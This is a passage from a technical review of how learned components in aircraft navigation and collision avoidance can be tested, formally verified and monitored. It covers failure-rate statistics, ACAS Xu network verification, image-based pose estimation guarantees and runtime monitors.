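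A network that learns in flight can adapt to a new load, unlike a frozen one, but it can also learn the wrong thing. Hager and colleagues found that larger networks predicted the magnetic readings slightly better but did not consistently improve the position estimate. They suspect the larger networks start to absorb the map signal or the inertial drift. A developer who measured only the magnetic error would choose the larger network and might get a worse position estimate.

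To limit this risk, they scale the network's output to about 400 nT and leave larger corrections to the Tolles-Lawson model. The output can still exceed that scale because the weights in the last layer can grow. They acknowledge that formally proving convergence remains a challenge, and call for a rigorous failure mode analysis of the whole signal chain.

Das, Chugh and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Aware Neural Networks*, take another approach and build physical laws into the network. Magnetic field lines always form closed loops, so they design the network to be unable to output a field that breaks this rule. They also make its output turn correctly when the sensor turns. Their best model has a root mean square error of 15.09 nT on test data, against 21.57 nT for the same model without the two constraints. (Their text gives a different figure for the unconstrained model, 28.76 nT.)

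These constraints exclude physically impossible fields, but a field that satisfies them can still be wrong. The magnetic field from an aircraft's wiring forms closed loops, as does the field from the Earth's crust, so the first constraint can't be used to tell them apart.

More basically, the test error is hard to interpret because Das and colleagues do not say how they divided their data between training and testing. They list the flights they used and say that they cut the recordings into ten-second windows. The best model's error was only slightly lower on the training data, at 13.09 nT. That small gap could mean that the model works well on new flights, or that the training and test windows came from the same flights. They also trained a second network on flight recordings to generate artificial data. If those recordings included test flights, the artificial data could also have given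 the model information about the test. They report no position error, and 15 nT is a large error where the crustal signal is only a few tens of nanoteslas.

Some systems have been tested in live trials as well as on recorded data. *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (2025) reports air and ground trials in which magnetic navigation outperformed a very accurate inertial system. Hager and colleagues mention field trials of a cold-start system, but its developers have not published the algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell how it would handle a new electrical load.

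### Matching the ground to stored imagery

An aircraft can find its position if a program recognises the ground in images from a downward-facing camera. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) describes a system for drones that first searches a satellite map for the area that most resembles the camera image, then matches points between the two images. The matched points fix the drone's position, much as runway corners do on approach.

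The networks learn which features to compare, whereas older programs used features designed by hand. The aim is for the same crossroads to give a similar result in both pictures despite differences in scale, angle and light. Many drones instead use a camera and inertial sensors to track their movement from one image to the next, but small errors add up because the position isn't checked against a map. Matching can correct this drift, and tracking can cover the gaps between good matches.

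Matching can fail when the satellite imagery is old or from a different season. Snow hides roads, harvests change the colour of fields, and builders may have altered a site since the image was taken. *NGPS* (2026), which presents a matching system for drones flying at 60 to 150 metres or higher, lists such changes among the main difficulties. *SWA-PF* (2025) weights possible positions by semantic features (categories such as road or building), which should change less between summer and winter than colours do, although deep snow can hide a road from any method.

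Matching fails differently over featureless terrain, such as open sea or unbroken forest, where many places on the map fit the image about equally well. A program that always returns the best match will still return one of them. Repeated patterns may be worse, because a match in an orchard with rows 5 metres apart could be wrong by exactly one row and still look excellent, much like the confusion between parallel runways. This reasoning is based on how matching works and doesn't show how often it would fail on a real route.

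Testing over an area whose satellite map was in the training set can be fair, because an aircraft would carry the map of its route anyway. But if the training and test camera images come from one flight, they share the same season, light and camera, so the test cannot reveal a seasonal failure. A better test would use summer flights for training and winter flights for testing, over ground that the camera had not filmed before.

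Results from drones also may not hold for airliners, partly because airliners fly much higher. A one-degree error in the camera's estimated tilt shifts the estimated point directly below the aircraft by about 1.7 metres at a height of 100 metres, but by about 175 metres at 10 km. Cloud is also much more likely to hide the ground from that height, leaving the system with no image to match.

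## How much testing would show that failures are rare enough?

Safety targets for aircraft are mostly rates per flight hour, but the tests described so far count errors per image, per simulated run or per flight. To show that a component meets a target, a developer has to convert between these rates and then collect enough trials to support the result.

### From frames to flight hours

A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 an hour. If a network gets each frame wrong with a probability of 10⁻⁴, it gets 3.6 frames an hour wrong on average, whether or not the errors are related. That rate is far above the 10⁻⁵ per hour allowed for a major failure condition, but one wrong frame is rarely a failure, because a filter can discard it.

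Suppose the software ignores any error that lasts fewer than three frames. If errors are independent, the chance that three given consecutive frames are all wrong is (10⁻⁴)³, or 10⁻¹². Such a run could start at any of about 36,000 frames in an hour, so an error would get through about 3.6×10⁻⁸ times an hour, which would be rare enough even for a hazardous failure condition.

If errors persist, so that nine out of ten wrong frames are followed by another, the network still gives 3.6 wrong frames an hour, but they come in runs of ten on average. There are 0.36 runs an hour, and 81% of them last at least three frames, so an error gets through the filter about 0.29 times an hour. That is eight million times more often than if errors were independent, with the same error rate per frame. To get down to 10⁻⁵ per hour, the filter would have to ignore errors lasting up to ten seconds, and an aircraft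 on approach can't wait that long for a usable estimate.

Developers can avoid the conversion by writing requirements for a period of time instead of a single frame. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) gives examples from industry. One requires an accurate runway detector to stay accurate for ten time units with a probability above 99%. Another requires a runway intrusion detector to notice an incursion within ten time units with a probability above 99.99%. Testers have to check these requirements on whole sequences, so persistent errors count against the component.

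### The rule of three

If a component fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. This chance is 5% when np = ln 20 ≈ 3, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

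The table applies this rule to the targets for each severity, assuming that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year.

| Failure condition | Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft | 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 1 year | Less than a day |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 100 years | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10,000 years | 10 years |
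| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1 million years | 1,000 years |

A single failure during testing raises the test time required for the major target from 300,000 hours to about 474,000. To have a good chance of passing, the component must also be much better than its target. A component that fails at exactly the target rate has only a 5% chance of completing the 300,000 hours without a failure. For a 90% chance, its failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the target. The test conditions must also resemble those in service. Hours spent landing on the same runway in the same light are hardly independent.

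Published tests of learned components usually use much looser requirements. *SAVER* required the taxiing aircraft to end up near the centreline with a probability of at least 90%. To check this at 99.9% confidence, one method needed 381 samples and another needed 126.

Conventional software doesn't undergo the billions of hours of testing that a neural network would need. Pai explains that the accepted guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous development process. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. But that development process does not suit a network's weights, and even a carefully trained network makes errors at a measurable rate. Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components.

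### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can perform on new inputs than on the examples used to measure it. The generalisation error is the average loss over all the inputs the model will encounter in service. Pai proves that this average equals the probability of failure per input when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Nobody can calculate the generalisation error exactly, because nobody knows how often every possible input will occur. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between it and the error rate on n examples:

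P(gap > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To keep the chance of a gap larger than ε below δ, a tester therefore needs at least ln(2/δ) / 2ε² examples. The examples must be independent, come from the same distribution as the inputs in service, and have played no part in choosing the model. Precision is expensive, because halving ε quadruples the number of examples. With δ at 0.001, measuring an error rate to within 10⁻⁵ takes 38 billion of them. (The rule of three needs far fewer because it applies only when there are no failures at all.)

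Developers would like to use the training data for this so that they don't have to hold any back for testing. But those data determined which network training produced, so the bound has to cover every network that training might have produced. The simplest way is to multiply the right-hand side of the inequality by the number of possible networks. For a network with two million weights, each stored in 32 bits, that number is 2 to the power of 64 million. With 30,000 training images, the limit on the gap is then about 27. Learning theorists call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 1 and a limit of 27 therefore rules nothing out.

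PAC-Bayes bounds are tighter. They apply to a probability distribution over networks around the trained one, and depend on how far training has moved that distribution from its starting point. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) credits them with the first non-vacuous values for networks with very many weights, though a non-vacuous bound can guarantee little more than an error rate below 100%. The bounds also cover a predictor whose weights are partly random, while an aircraft would normally carry a single network with fixed weights.

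*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) describes generalisation bounds as very pessimistic compared with observed performance, and notes that developers commonly train networks on far fewer examples than the theory requires. A network with a loose bound may still perform well, but the developer has to rely on having enough separate test data to show it.

### The emergency braking study

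*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) proposed using a generalisation bound in the hazard analysis of the whole system. Pai's 2025 study works in the other direction, from the hazard analysis down to the model. Its example is the No Entry sign detector described earlier, part of an aircraft emergency braking system. The system can warn the pilots and apply the brakes, but the study covers only the warnings.

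Pai's target is to lose at most one sign in 5,000. With six detections needed out of twelve images, this limits the miss rate per image to 0.124, which he rounds down to 0.1 for testing. He sets the tolerance ε to half the difference between these two limits, or 0.012. With δ at 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality then requires 26,393 independent images. Pai considers this figure pessimistic and thinks other statistical methods could reduce it.

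By the rule of three, testing the original target directly would take 15,000 independent encounters with signs, all of them successful. Each encounter supplies twelve closely related images. If the system had to be a hundred times safer, the direct test would grow to 1.5 million encounters, but the per-image limit would fall only from 0.124 to about 0.06. The limit can stay this loose only because the calculation treats the twelve images as independent.

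Pai accepts that they are not, but argues that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, which testers must then verify on realistic sequences. He also argues that random errors lie between a detector that is always right and one that is always wrong, so a requirement derived from random errors covers the worst tolerable case. This second argument is unconvincing, because a detector whose misses all fall on the same few signs can meet the per-image limit and still miss too many signs. Testers therefore also have to check the target for whole signs, which again requires the 15,000 encounters.

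The derivation also assumes that the camera works, that nothing else at the airport looks like a No Entry sign, and that the mix of conditions stays stable over time. Pai leaves out false alarms, and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. The result also depends on modelling choices. An earlier assessment of the same system required five detections in twelve images and allowed a miss rate of 19%. By Pai's formula, a system that just met those requirements would lose about one sign in 2,500, twice his target.

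### Statistical verification of a landing system

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed by testing mostly where failures are likely, then correcting for this choice. If a condition x occurs in service with probability p(x), but the tester selects it with probability q(x), the tester weights each failure there by p(x)/q(x). For example, if the tester selects a condition a hundred times as often as it occurs in service, each failure there counts as a hundredth of a failure.

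In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied this idea to a runway detector from Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. They varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway in the X-Plane simulator. Their program fits a statistical model that predicts where the detector will miss the runway. In each round it tests three new conditions: one where the prediction is very uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one where failure seems likely. In 333 rounds, it ran the detector 999 times and found 571 misses, while ordinary random sampling would have found about six. After weighting, the estimated probability of a miss was 5.8×10⁻³.

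On an artificial problem with a similar failure region and a known answer, the method's estimate was off by less than 1% after 999 runs, while estimates from four simpler ways of choosing the points were off by 26% to 58%. But the final estimate comes from the statistical model, which the program evaluates on a grid of 500 by 500 conditions. With six variables instead of two, such a grid would have more than 10¹⁶ points. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the grid may not scale to more variables and suggest other sampling methods for those problems.

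Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, build a certification argument around this method. They rate an undetected runway as a major failure condition and allow it once in 10,000 approaches. The estimate of 5.8×10⁻³ is 58 times that limit, and they use it to illustrate an applicant's options. The applicant could switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where they say it would meet the requirement. The applicant could also improve the network, telling its developers the general characteristics of the failures but withholding the test images.

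These two numbers are not directly comparable, because the requirement is per approach and the estimate is the chance of a miss in one image at a randomly drawn angle and distance. An approach contains hundreds of images, and a detector might miss the runway in all the distant ones without endangering the landing. The estimate also depends on how often the testers assume each distance occurs. About 5% of draws are beyond 2 nautical miles under the assumptions of Moss and colleagues, and about 18% under those of Durand and colleagues. Yet both papers report 5.8×10⁻³, one after 333 rounds and the other after 33, so at least one of them may describe the experiment inaccurately. The test also counts only missed runways, not cases where the detector finds the wrong runway or misplaces the corners.

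Real flights could supply some of the missing evidence. Durand and colleagues set aside 3,488 real images for testing, but they came from only nine flights. Even if the detector had succeeded on all nine, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 28% per flight. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ per approach with the same confidence takes about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Xwing's cargo airline was making more than 400 flights a week at the time, so it could have recorded that many approaches in about 75 weeks. Engineers could replay the recordings through a retrained network, provided nobody had used them for training. The result would apply mainly to the airline's own airports, because Durand and colleagues train the detector on every runway where they expect the aircraft to operate.

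Later work extends the sampling from single images to sequences of events. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) choose each disturbance according to the system's current state. This gave more accurate estimates than ordinary random sampling on four test systems. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a generative model to produce likely failure sequences. It aims to cover several kinds of failure, whereas older search methods tend to find only one. Both methods need a realistic model of how often each disturbance occurs.

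### Estimating the error in each image

An average failure rate can hide large differences between conditions. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019) instead predict a range of likely errors for each image. They trained a network on simulated images from clear middays to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline, then fitted a statistical model to the network's errors on 600 images from clear and overcast middays. For a new image, this model predicts the network's error and gives a standard deviation for it. A user can then calculate the probability that the error is within a given limit.

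On other images from the same conditions, 68% of errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two. A bell curve would give 68% and 95%, so errors beyond two standard deviations were nearly twice as common as the model implied. For failures as rare as 10⁻⁵, the relevant errors on a bell curve are those beyond 4.4 standard deviations, much further out than the test examined. The stated uncertainty rose in fog and in the evening, which is encouraging. Asaadi and colleagues left the link between these errors and the aircraft's path to future work, and *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) reports extending the approach to properties of a whole aviation system.

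### Simulation, redundancy and less critical uses

Simulation is the cheapest way to add trials. A thousand computers running in real time could simulate 300,000 hours in under two weeks, although three billion hours would still take them about 340 years. Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of hours needed. However, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out that such methods don't necessarily cover every scenario and therefore give no guarantee. If one real flight hour in 10,000 involves conditions missing from the simulator, and the component might fail in all of them, no amount of simulation can bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour. Moss and colleagues suggest flying a sample of the safe test points and comparing the results with the simulator's. This would check the simulator's realism but not the conditions it leaves out.

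Redundancy lowers the reliability required of each component. If two networks each fail once in 1,000 approaches, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million approaches. If 5% of their failures have a shared cause, they fail together about fifty times as often.

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) try to reduce shared causes of failure by combining two networks with different designs, written in different programming languages by different people and trained on images from different simulators. A monitor withholds the output if the networks name different signs or if their bounding boxes overlap by less than 32%. Dmitriev et al. argue that the whole system can therefore meet DAL C with each network meeting only DAL D.

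The precautions are sensible, but they don't show that the networks fail independently. Both learned from simulated images of the same three airports, and a sign hidden by snow is hard for either to read. The overlap limit is also loose, since two equal boxes half a width apart would pass. Dmitriev and colleagues chose this limit to keep the output available more than 95% of the time, and they do not report how often both networks made the same mistake. Of the 552 images in their published count, 48 show snow. Even if the networks shared no mistakes on those 48, the upper bound on the rate of shared mistakes in snow would be about 6%. A developer who doesn't want to assume independence has to test the pair together, which takes as many trials as testing a single component against the original target.

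Restricting a component to less critical uses reduces the evidence needed without relying on a simulator or on independence. Ten aircraft could collect the 3,000 hours needed for a minor failure condition in about five weeks. This works only if the rest of the system, including the crew, limits the consequences of an error. Pai's target assumes that pilots look out for No Entry signs themselves. If they came to rely on the warning, a missed sign could be more than a minor failure, and the same test results would no longer be enough.

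## Can the absence of a failure be proved?

Testing can show that a component rarely fails, but only a proof can show that it never does. Formal verification is the search for such a proof, usually by a program called a verifier. For a neural network, an engineer states a set of inputs and a property, and the verifier tries to prove that the output has the property for every input in the set. If it can't, it may find a counterexample, an input in the set that violates the property, or run out of time. A proof doesn't cover inputs outside the set or properties that nobody stated.

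### A proof on a small network

Many networks are built from ReLU units (rectified linear units). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. Take a network with one input x, two ReLU units a and b, and an output y:

a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
y = a + b

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1. A quick method is to track the range of each value. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it ignores that a and b can't both be 1.

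Splitting the problem into cases gives an exact answer. When x is 0 or more, b is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. When x is negative, a is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds. If the engineer had claimed that y never exceeds 0.9, x = 0.95 would be a counterexample.

Each ReLU unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2×10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. Their program, also called Reluplex, usually avoids most of it by delaying splitting into cases. It starts with a guess for every value in the network and repairs the values that break a rule, one at a time.

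They demonstrate it on the network above by asking whether y can be at least 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0. Since y is too small, it raises y to 0.5, and then raises a to 0.5 to make the sum right. Now a no longer matches x, so it raises x to 0.5 as well. Since b is still correctly 0, every rule holds, and Reluplex has found the answer x = 0.5 without splitting any unit into cases. On larger networks it splits a unit only after repairing it five times, and splitting about a tenth of the units often settled all the others.

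### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its tables of scores take up over 2 GB, which *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes as too much for older avionics. Researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the tables in about 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values). Each has 300 ReLU units and takes five numbers: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), and both speeds. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories, which are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

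These networks became the standard test case for verifiers because they have few inputs and each input has a physical meaning. An engineer can describe a situation as a set of input ranges and often state the right advice for it. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties.

| Situation and required output | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
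| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder close ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Four situations with a near or distant intruder: one correct advisory in each | 1 each | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
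| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

The 35 refutations were acceptable behaviour. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, so the property was too strict. The refutation in the last row was a real defect, because the network disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. One of the proofs took 50 hours for a single network. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) later used Reluplex to prove 177 regions of the input space safe from some or all wrong advisories.

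A correct proof can still be about a property that matters little. In the third row, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and the aircraft are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they are less than a second from meeting. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the aircraft about 20 feet sideways, which is too little to avoid a near miss, defined as passing within 500 feet. A network could therefore satisfy this property and still not prevent the collision.

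### From single decisions to whole encounters

To prove that the aircraft avoid each other, a verifier has to model how they move. Bak and Tran (2022) attempted this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. Real encounters are harder, but Bak and Tran argue that the system should at least be safe under these ideal conditions.

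Bak and Tran rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees before passing them to the networks. This made the number of possible inputs finite, so a computer could run the networks on them. They divided all possible near misses into about 1.27 million groups and searched backwards from each group. The search found the states one second earlier from which the networks' advice would lead there, and repeated this step until it ran out of earlier states or reached the beginning of an encounter, when the aircraft were about 10 nautical miles apart. Bak and Tran then replayed the dangerous encounters on the original networks, without rounding.

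Bak and Tran found near misses within a minute. In one, a faster intruder was catching up from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its way, but the networks turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path. In another, the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees, which is the same direction written differently. The advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near miss, and they suspect that the jump in the input caused it.

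With the intruder's speed unrestricted, researchers proved the system safe when the aircraft itself flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes, but it applies to the system with rounded inputs, not the original networks. At 964 feet per second, the researchers found another near miss with the original networks.

Random simulation would have been a poor way to find these encounters. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near misses per batch of 1.5 million simulations when the aircraft flew at the same altitude. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches had none.

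Researchers have proved whole encounters safe for simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports such proofs for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two research systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. According to Bak and Tran, an analysis of HorizontalCAS took 227 hours of processor time, even with the two aircraft's speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. Using their own method at the same fixed speeds, they proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute, again with rounded inputs.

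In operation, ACAS Xu uses certified lookup tables rather than these networks, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026), which describes networks only as a proposal. In 2018, *Compositional Verification* described the FAA as exploring the 45-network version. The performance standard for ACAS Xu, DO-386, came out in December 2020, according to sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021). The near misses Bak and Tran found therefore concern an early prototype. They tested only the networks, so the tables may or may not make the same mistakes.

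Boniol and colleagues compress the tables into decision diagrams that reproduce every entry exactly. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies a hybrid of a network and a lookup table, meant to have the network's small size and the table's provable correctness. If exact compression makes the tables small enough for an aircraft's computer, developers have little reason to accept a network's approximation errors for this task.

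### Rounding errors

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. In single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. Subtracting 100 million then leaves 0. If the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. *No Soundness in the Real World*, a 2025 paper on deployed networks, explains that a calculation's result can depend on the precision and the order of operations, both of which may differ between a developer's workstation and the aircraft.

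A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) show that verifiers that ignore rounding are unsound, using a search that finds inputs for which a verifier's claims are wrong. Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic. Katz and colleagues measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recomputed the equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

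These rounding errors are usually tiny, so they matter mainly when two advisories have almost the same score. Engineers could rule out most of them by proving that the correct advisory's score is better than any other by more than rounding could change. Bak and Tran's method avoids the problem in the verifier because it runs the actual networks, but the proof would apply to the aircraft only if its computer gave the same answers as the one that produced the proof.

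### Why images are harder

Nobody can write down the set of all valid runway images the way an engineer can write down a range such as "between 1,500 and 1,800 feet". Doing so would require limits on the pixel values that admit a runway in haze, at dusk or with worn paint, and exclude everything else. Even the taxiing networks that use 8 by 16 grey pixels have about 10³⁰⁸ possible inputs if each pixel has 256 shades. Nearly all of these are noise, for which no position is correct. Researchers have tried three ways of defining a smaller set.

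One way to define the set of images is to start from a known image and let every pixel change by a small amount. The set is then a list of ranges, as for ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues ran this kind of test on one ACAS Xu network, using its five inputs instead of pixels. For one set of input values, they found that a change of 0.05 could alter the advisory and proved that a change of 0.025 could not. For another, they proved that no change of up to 0.1 could alter it, and the proof took four hours. The adaptive stress tests of a taxiing network relied on a similar analysis of images.

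For a keypoint network, the property might be that no runway corner moves by more than half a pixel. The pose calculation would turn this into a limit in metres, which can be disappointingly large. For the runway 5 km away in the earlier example, it would be almost 200 metres. The proof would also show only that the corners stay close to where the network put them in the original image, which could be on the wrong runway.

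Limiting each pixel's change to a few percent also excludes most of what happens on a real approach. When the aircraft moves enough to shift the runway's edge by one pixel, some pixels may change from dark grass to pale concrete, which far exceeds the limit. A test around one image may therefore not cover another taken a moment later. The limit also allows fine patterns of noise that no camera would plausibly record, so a network can fail the test for reasons that would never matter in flight.

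Another way is to train a generative model to stand in for the camera. The model takes the aircraft's position and heading and outputs a plausible image, which goes into the network being verified. The two form one longer network whose inputs are in metres and degrees, so an engineer can again state the set of inputs as ranges. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, write that such methods have been used to verify vision-based controllers in specific scenarios.

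The proof then covers only the images that the generative model can produce. If the model's training images contained no shadows, it probably won't generate any, and the proof won't cover them. The model may also draw the scene slightly wrong. For example, given a position 3 metres left of the centreline, it may generate the view from 2.5 metres. The proof would then count an estimate of 3 metres as correct for that image, when the right answer is 2.5. Engineers can find such errors only by comparing generated images with real ones.

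The remaining approach replaces the trained camera model with geometry. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses the equations of perspective to relate the aircraft's position to the image that a landing network receives. It combines these equations with the network and splits the problem of verifying a safe landing into smaller problems that existing verifiers can check. The camera model needs no training images, so it can't have gaps caused by missing training data, but its images contain only what an engineer has described in equations.

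### Pose estimation with a guaranteed bound

Santa Cruz and colleagues use geometry to design a pose estimator with a guaranteed limit on its error, instead of verifying one that already exists. They describe a flat object, such as the painted markings at a runway threshold, as a set of polygons. Their camera model calculates where each corner of a polygon appears, then tests every pixel to see whether it lies inside. The result is a black-and-white image for any chosen pose. They train a network on these images to recover the pose, and test it on a regular grid of poses. This gives a limit on the error everywhere between the grid points:

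error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

Here η is the grid spacing and ε is the largest error at any grid point. L₁ limits how much the image can change when the camera moves, and L₂ limits how much the estimate can change when the image does. The formula includes δ, the largest distance between two poses that produce identical images, because no estimator could tell those poses apart. The formula works because every pose is close to a tested one, and the estimate can't change much over that short distance.

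For the runway markings, the grid had about 5.8 million poses spaced 50 mm and 5 degrees apart. No two of them gave the same image, so the team set δ to 0. They used 1 for L₁ and measured 0.3976 for L₂. The largest error on the grid was 1,963 mm, so the guaranteed limit is 50 × 1.3976 + 1,963, or about 2,033 mm. The limit for rotation is 31 degrees.

These limits are very loose. The markings were a simulated scale model, 0.3 by 0.1 metres, at a distance of 1.2 to 4 metres. At a hundred times that scale, the position could be wrong by about 200 metres at a distance of 120 to 400 metres. On the same scale model, a program that ignored the image and always answered with the middle of the permitted range would never be wrong by more than about 1.64 metres or 20 degrees, so the guarantee for the runway is weaker than one that needs no camera.

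The estimator usually does much better, with median errors of 128 mm and 2.5 degrees. The method gives a more useful guarantee for a traffic sign. The estimator's errors there are at most 434 mm and 22 degrees, while always guessing the middle of the range could be wrong by about 816 mm and 45 degrees.

The mathematics also has a gap. In a black-and-white image, a pixel switches from 0 to 1 at an exact camera position, so an arbitrarily small movement can change its value by 1. Strictly, no finite L₁ can hold for such images, and the value of 1 is at best an approximation. δ comes only from the grid points, so two poses between them might still look identical.

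The team also compared the network with conventional programs that find points on the markings and solve for the pose, much as runway keypoint systems do. The most accurate of these had a median position error of 23 mm but gave no usable answer for about 11% of the test poses. The network with the guarantee always gave an answer, and its worst rotation error was 18 degrees, compared with 23 degrees for the keypoint program. Keypoints were more accurate on a typical image, so getting the guarantee meant giving up that accuracy.

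### Does the proof hold for a real camera?

The main objection to all this work is that a proof about a modelled camera gives little reason to trust a real one. The failures in earlier tests came from dusk, shadows, interrupted markings and a river mistaken for a runway. A model that contains only clean, fully visible markings includes none of these conditions, so a proof based on it would not have ruled out any of those failures.

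This objection is much weaker against counterexamples than against proofs. Bak and Tran's networks failed with perfect sensors and an intruder that never turned, and there is little reason to expect more realistic conditions to make them safe. (A counterexample from a generative model is less convincing, because the image may be one that no camera would record.)

Santa Cruz and colleagues respond by including the difference between the model and the camera in the guarantee. They allow a certain number of pixels to be wrong and add L₂ times the square root of that number to the limit. A cluster of wrong pixels along one edge of the markings counts the same as random, scattered noise. For the traffic sign, they compared generated images with those from a real camera and found corresponding corners up to about 3 pixels apart. If an outline 600 pixels long were off by 3 pixels all the way round,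 about 1,800 pixels would be wrong, which would add 7 mm and 7 degrees to the limits.

They also used a real camera to record 1,320 frames of the model runway markings with other objects in view. In the twelve frames they show, the errors stayed within the guaranteed limits.

This works well for small differences, but it doesn't cover the conditions that have caused the most trouble. Santa Cruz and colleagues state that a large obstruction or a change in overall lighting would make more pixels wrong than the proof allows. The proof also doesn't cover the earlier step that converts the camera's output to black and white, which a shadow across the paint could easily disrupt. In their setup, this step averaged ten 100-millisecond frames. An airliner on approach covers about 70 metres in that second, so the averaged image would be badly blurred.

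To rely on such a proof, a developer would have to show through testing that real images stay within the pixel allowance. By the rule of three, confirming that no more than one approach in 10,000 has an image outside the allowance would again take about 30,000 approaches. The proof does make those flights more useful, because the number of wrong pixels depends on the camera and the geometric model but not on the network. The developer could retrain the network, calculate a new limit, and keep using the same measurements.

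## Can the aircraft detect a wrong output in flight?

A runtime monitor is a program on the aircraft that checks a learned component's outputs as they arrive and rejects those that look unreliable. It has no correct answer to compare them with, so it relies on indirect signs in the image, inside the network or in the output. Every monitor accepts some wrong outputs and rejects some correct ones, and after a rejection the aircraft needs another way to navigate.

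### Inputs, internal features and outputs

One way to check the input is to test whether the aircraft is inside the operational design domain. Dario and colleagues built a monitor that compares the aircraft's position and attitude with their cone of normal approach paths. Engineers can verify simple rules like these, but the position has to come from a source other than the camera, such as GPS. If the camera is meant to replace GPS during an outage, the monitor loses its input just when the aircraft starts to depend on the camera.

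Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an image is unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues calculate four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fit a curve to each property's values across the training images and reject a new image if any property falls in the extremes of its range, such as the outermost 1%. That setting would reject between 1% and 4% of images like those in the training set, depending on how often the same image is extreme in more than one property. The check should catch darkness or heavy blur. It might well have missed the river that Daedalean's prototype mistook for a runway, because a river with two bridges can have ordinary brightness and edges.

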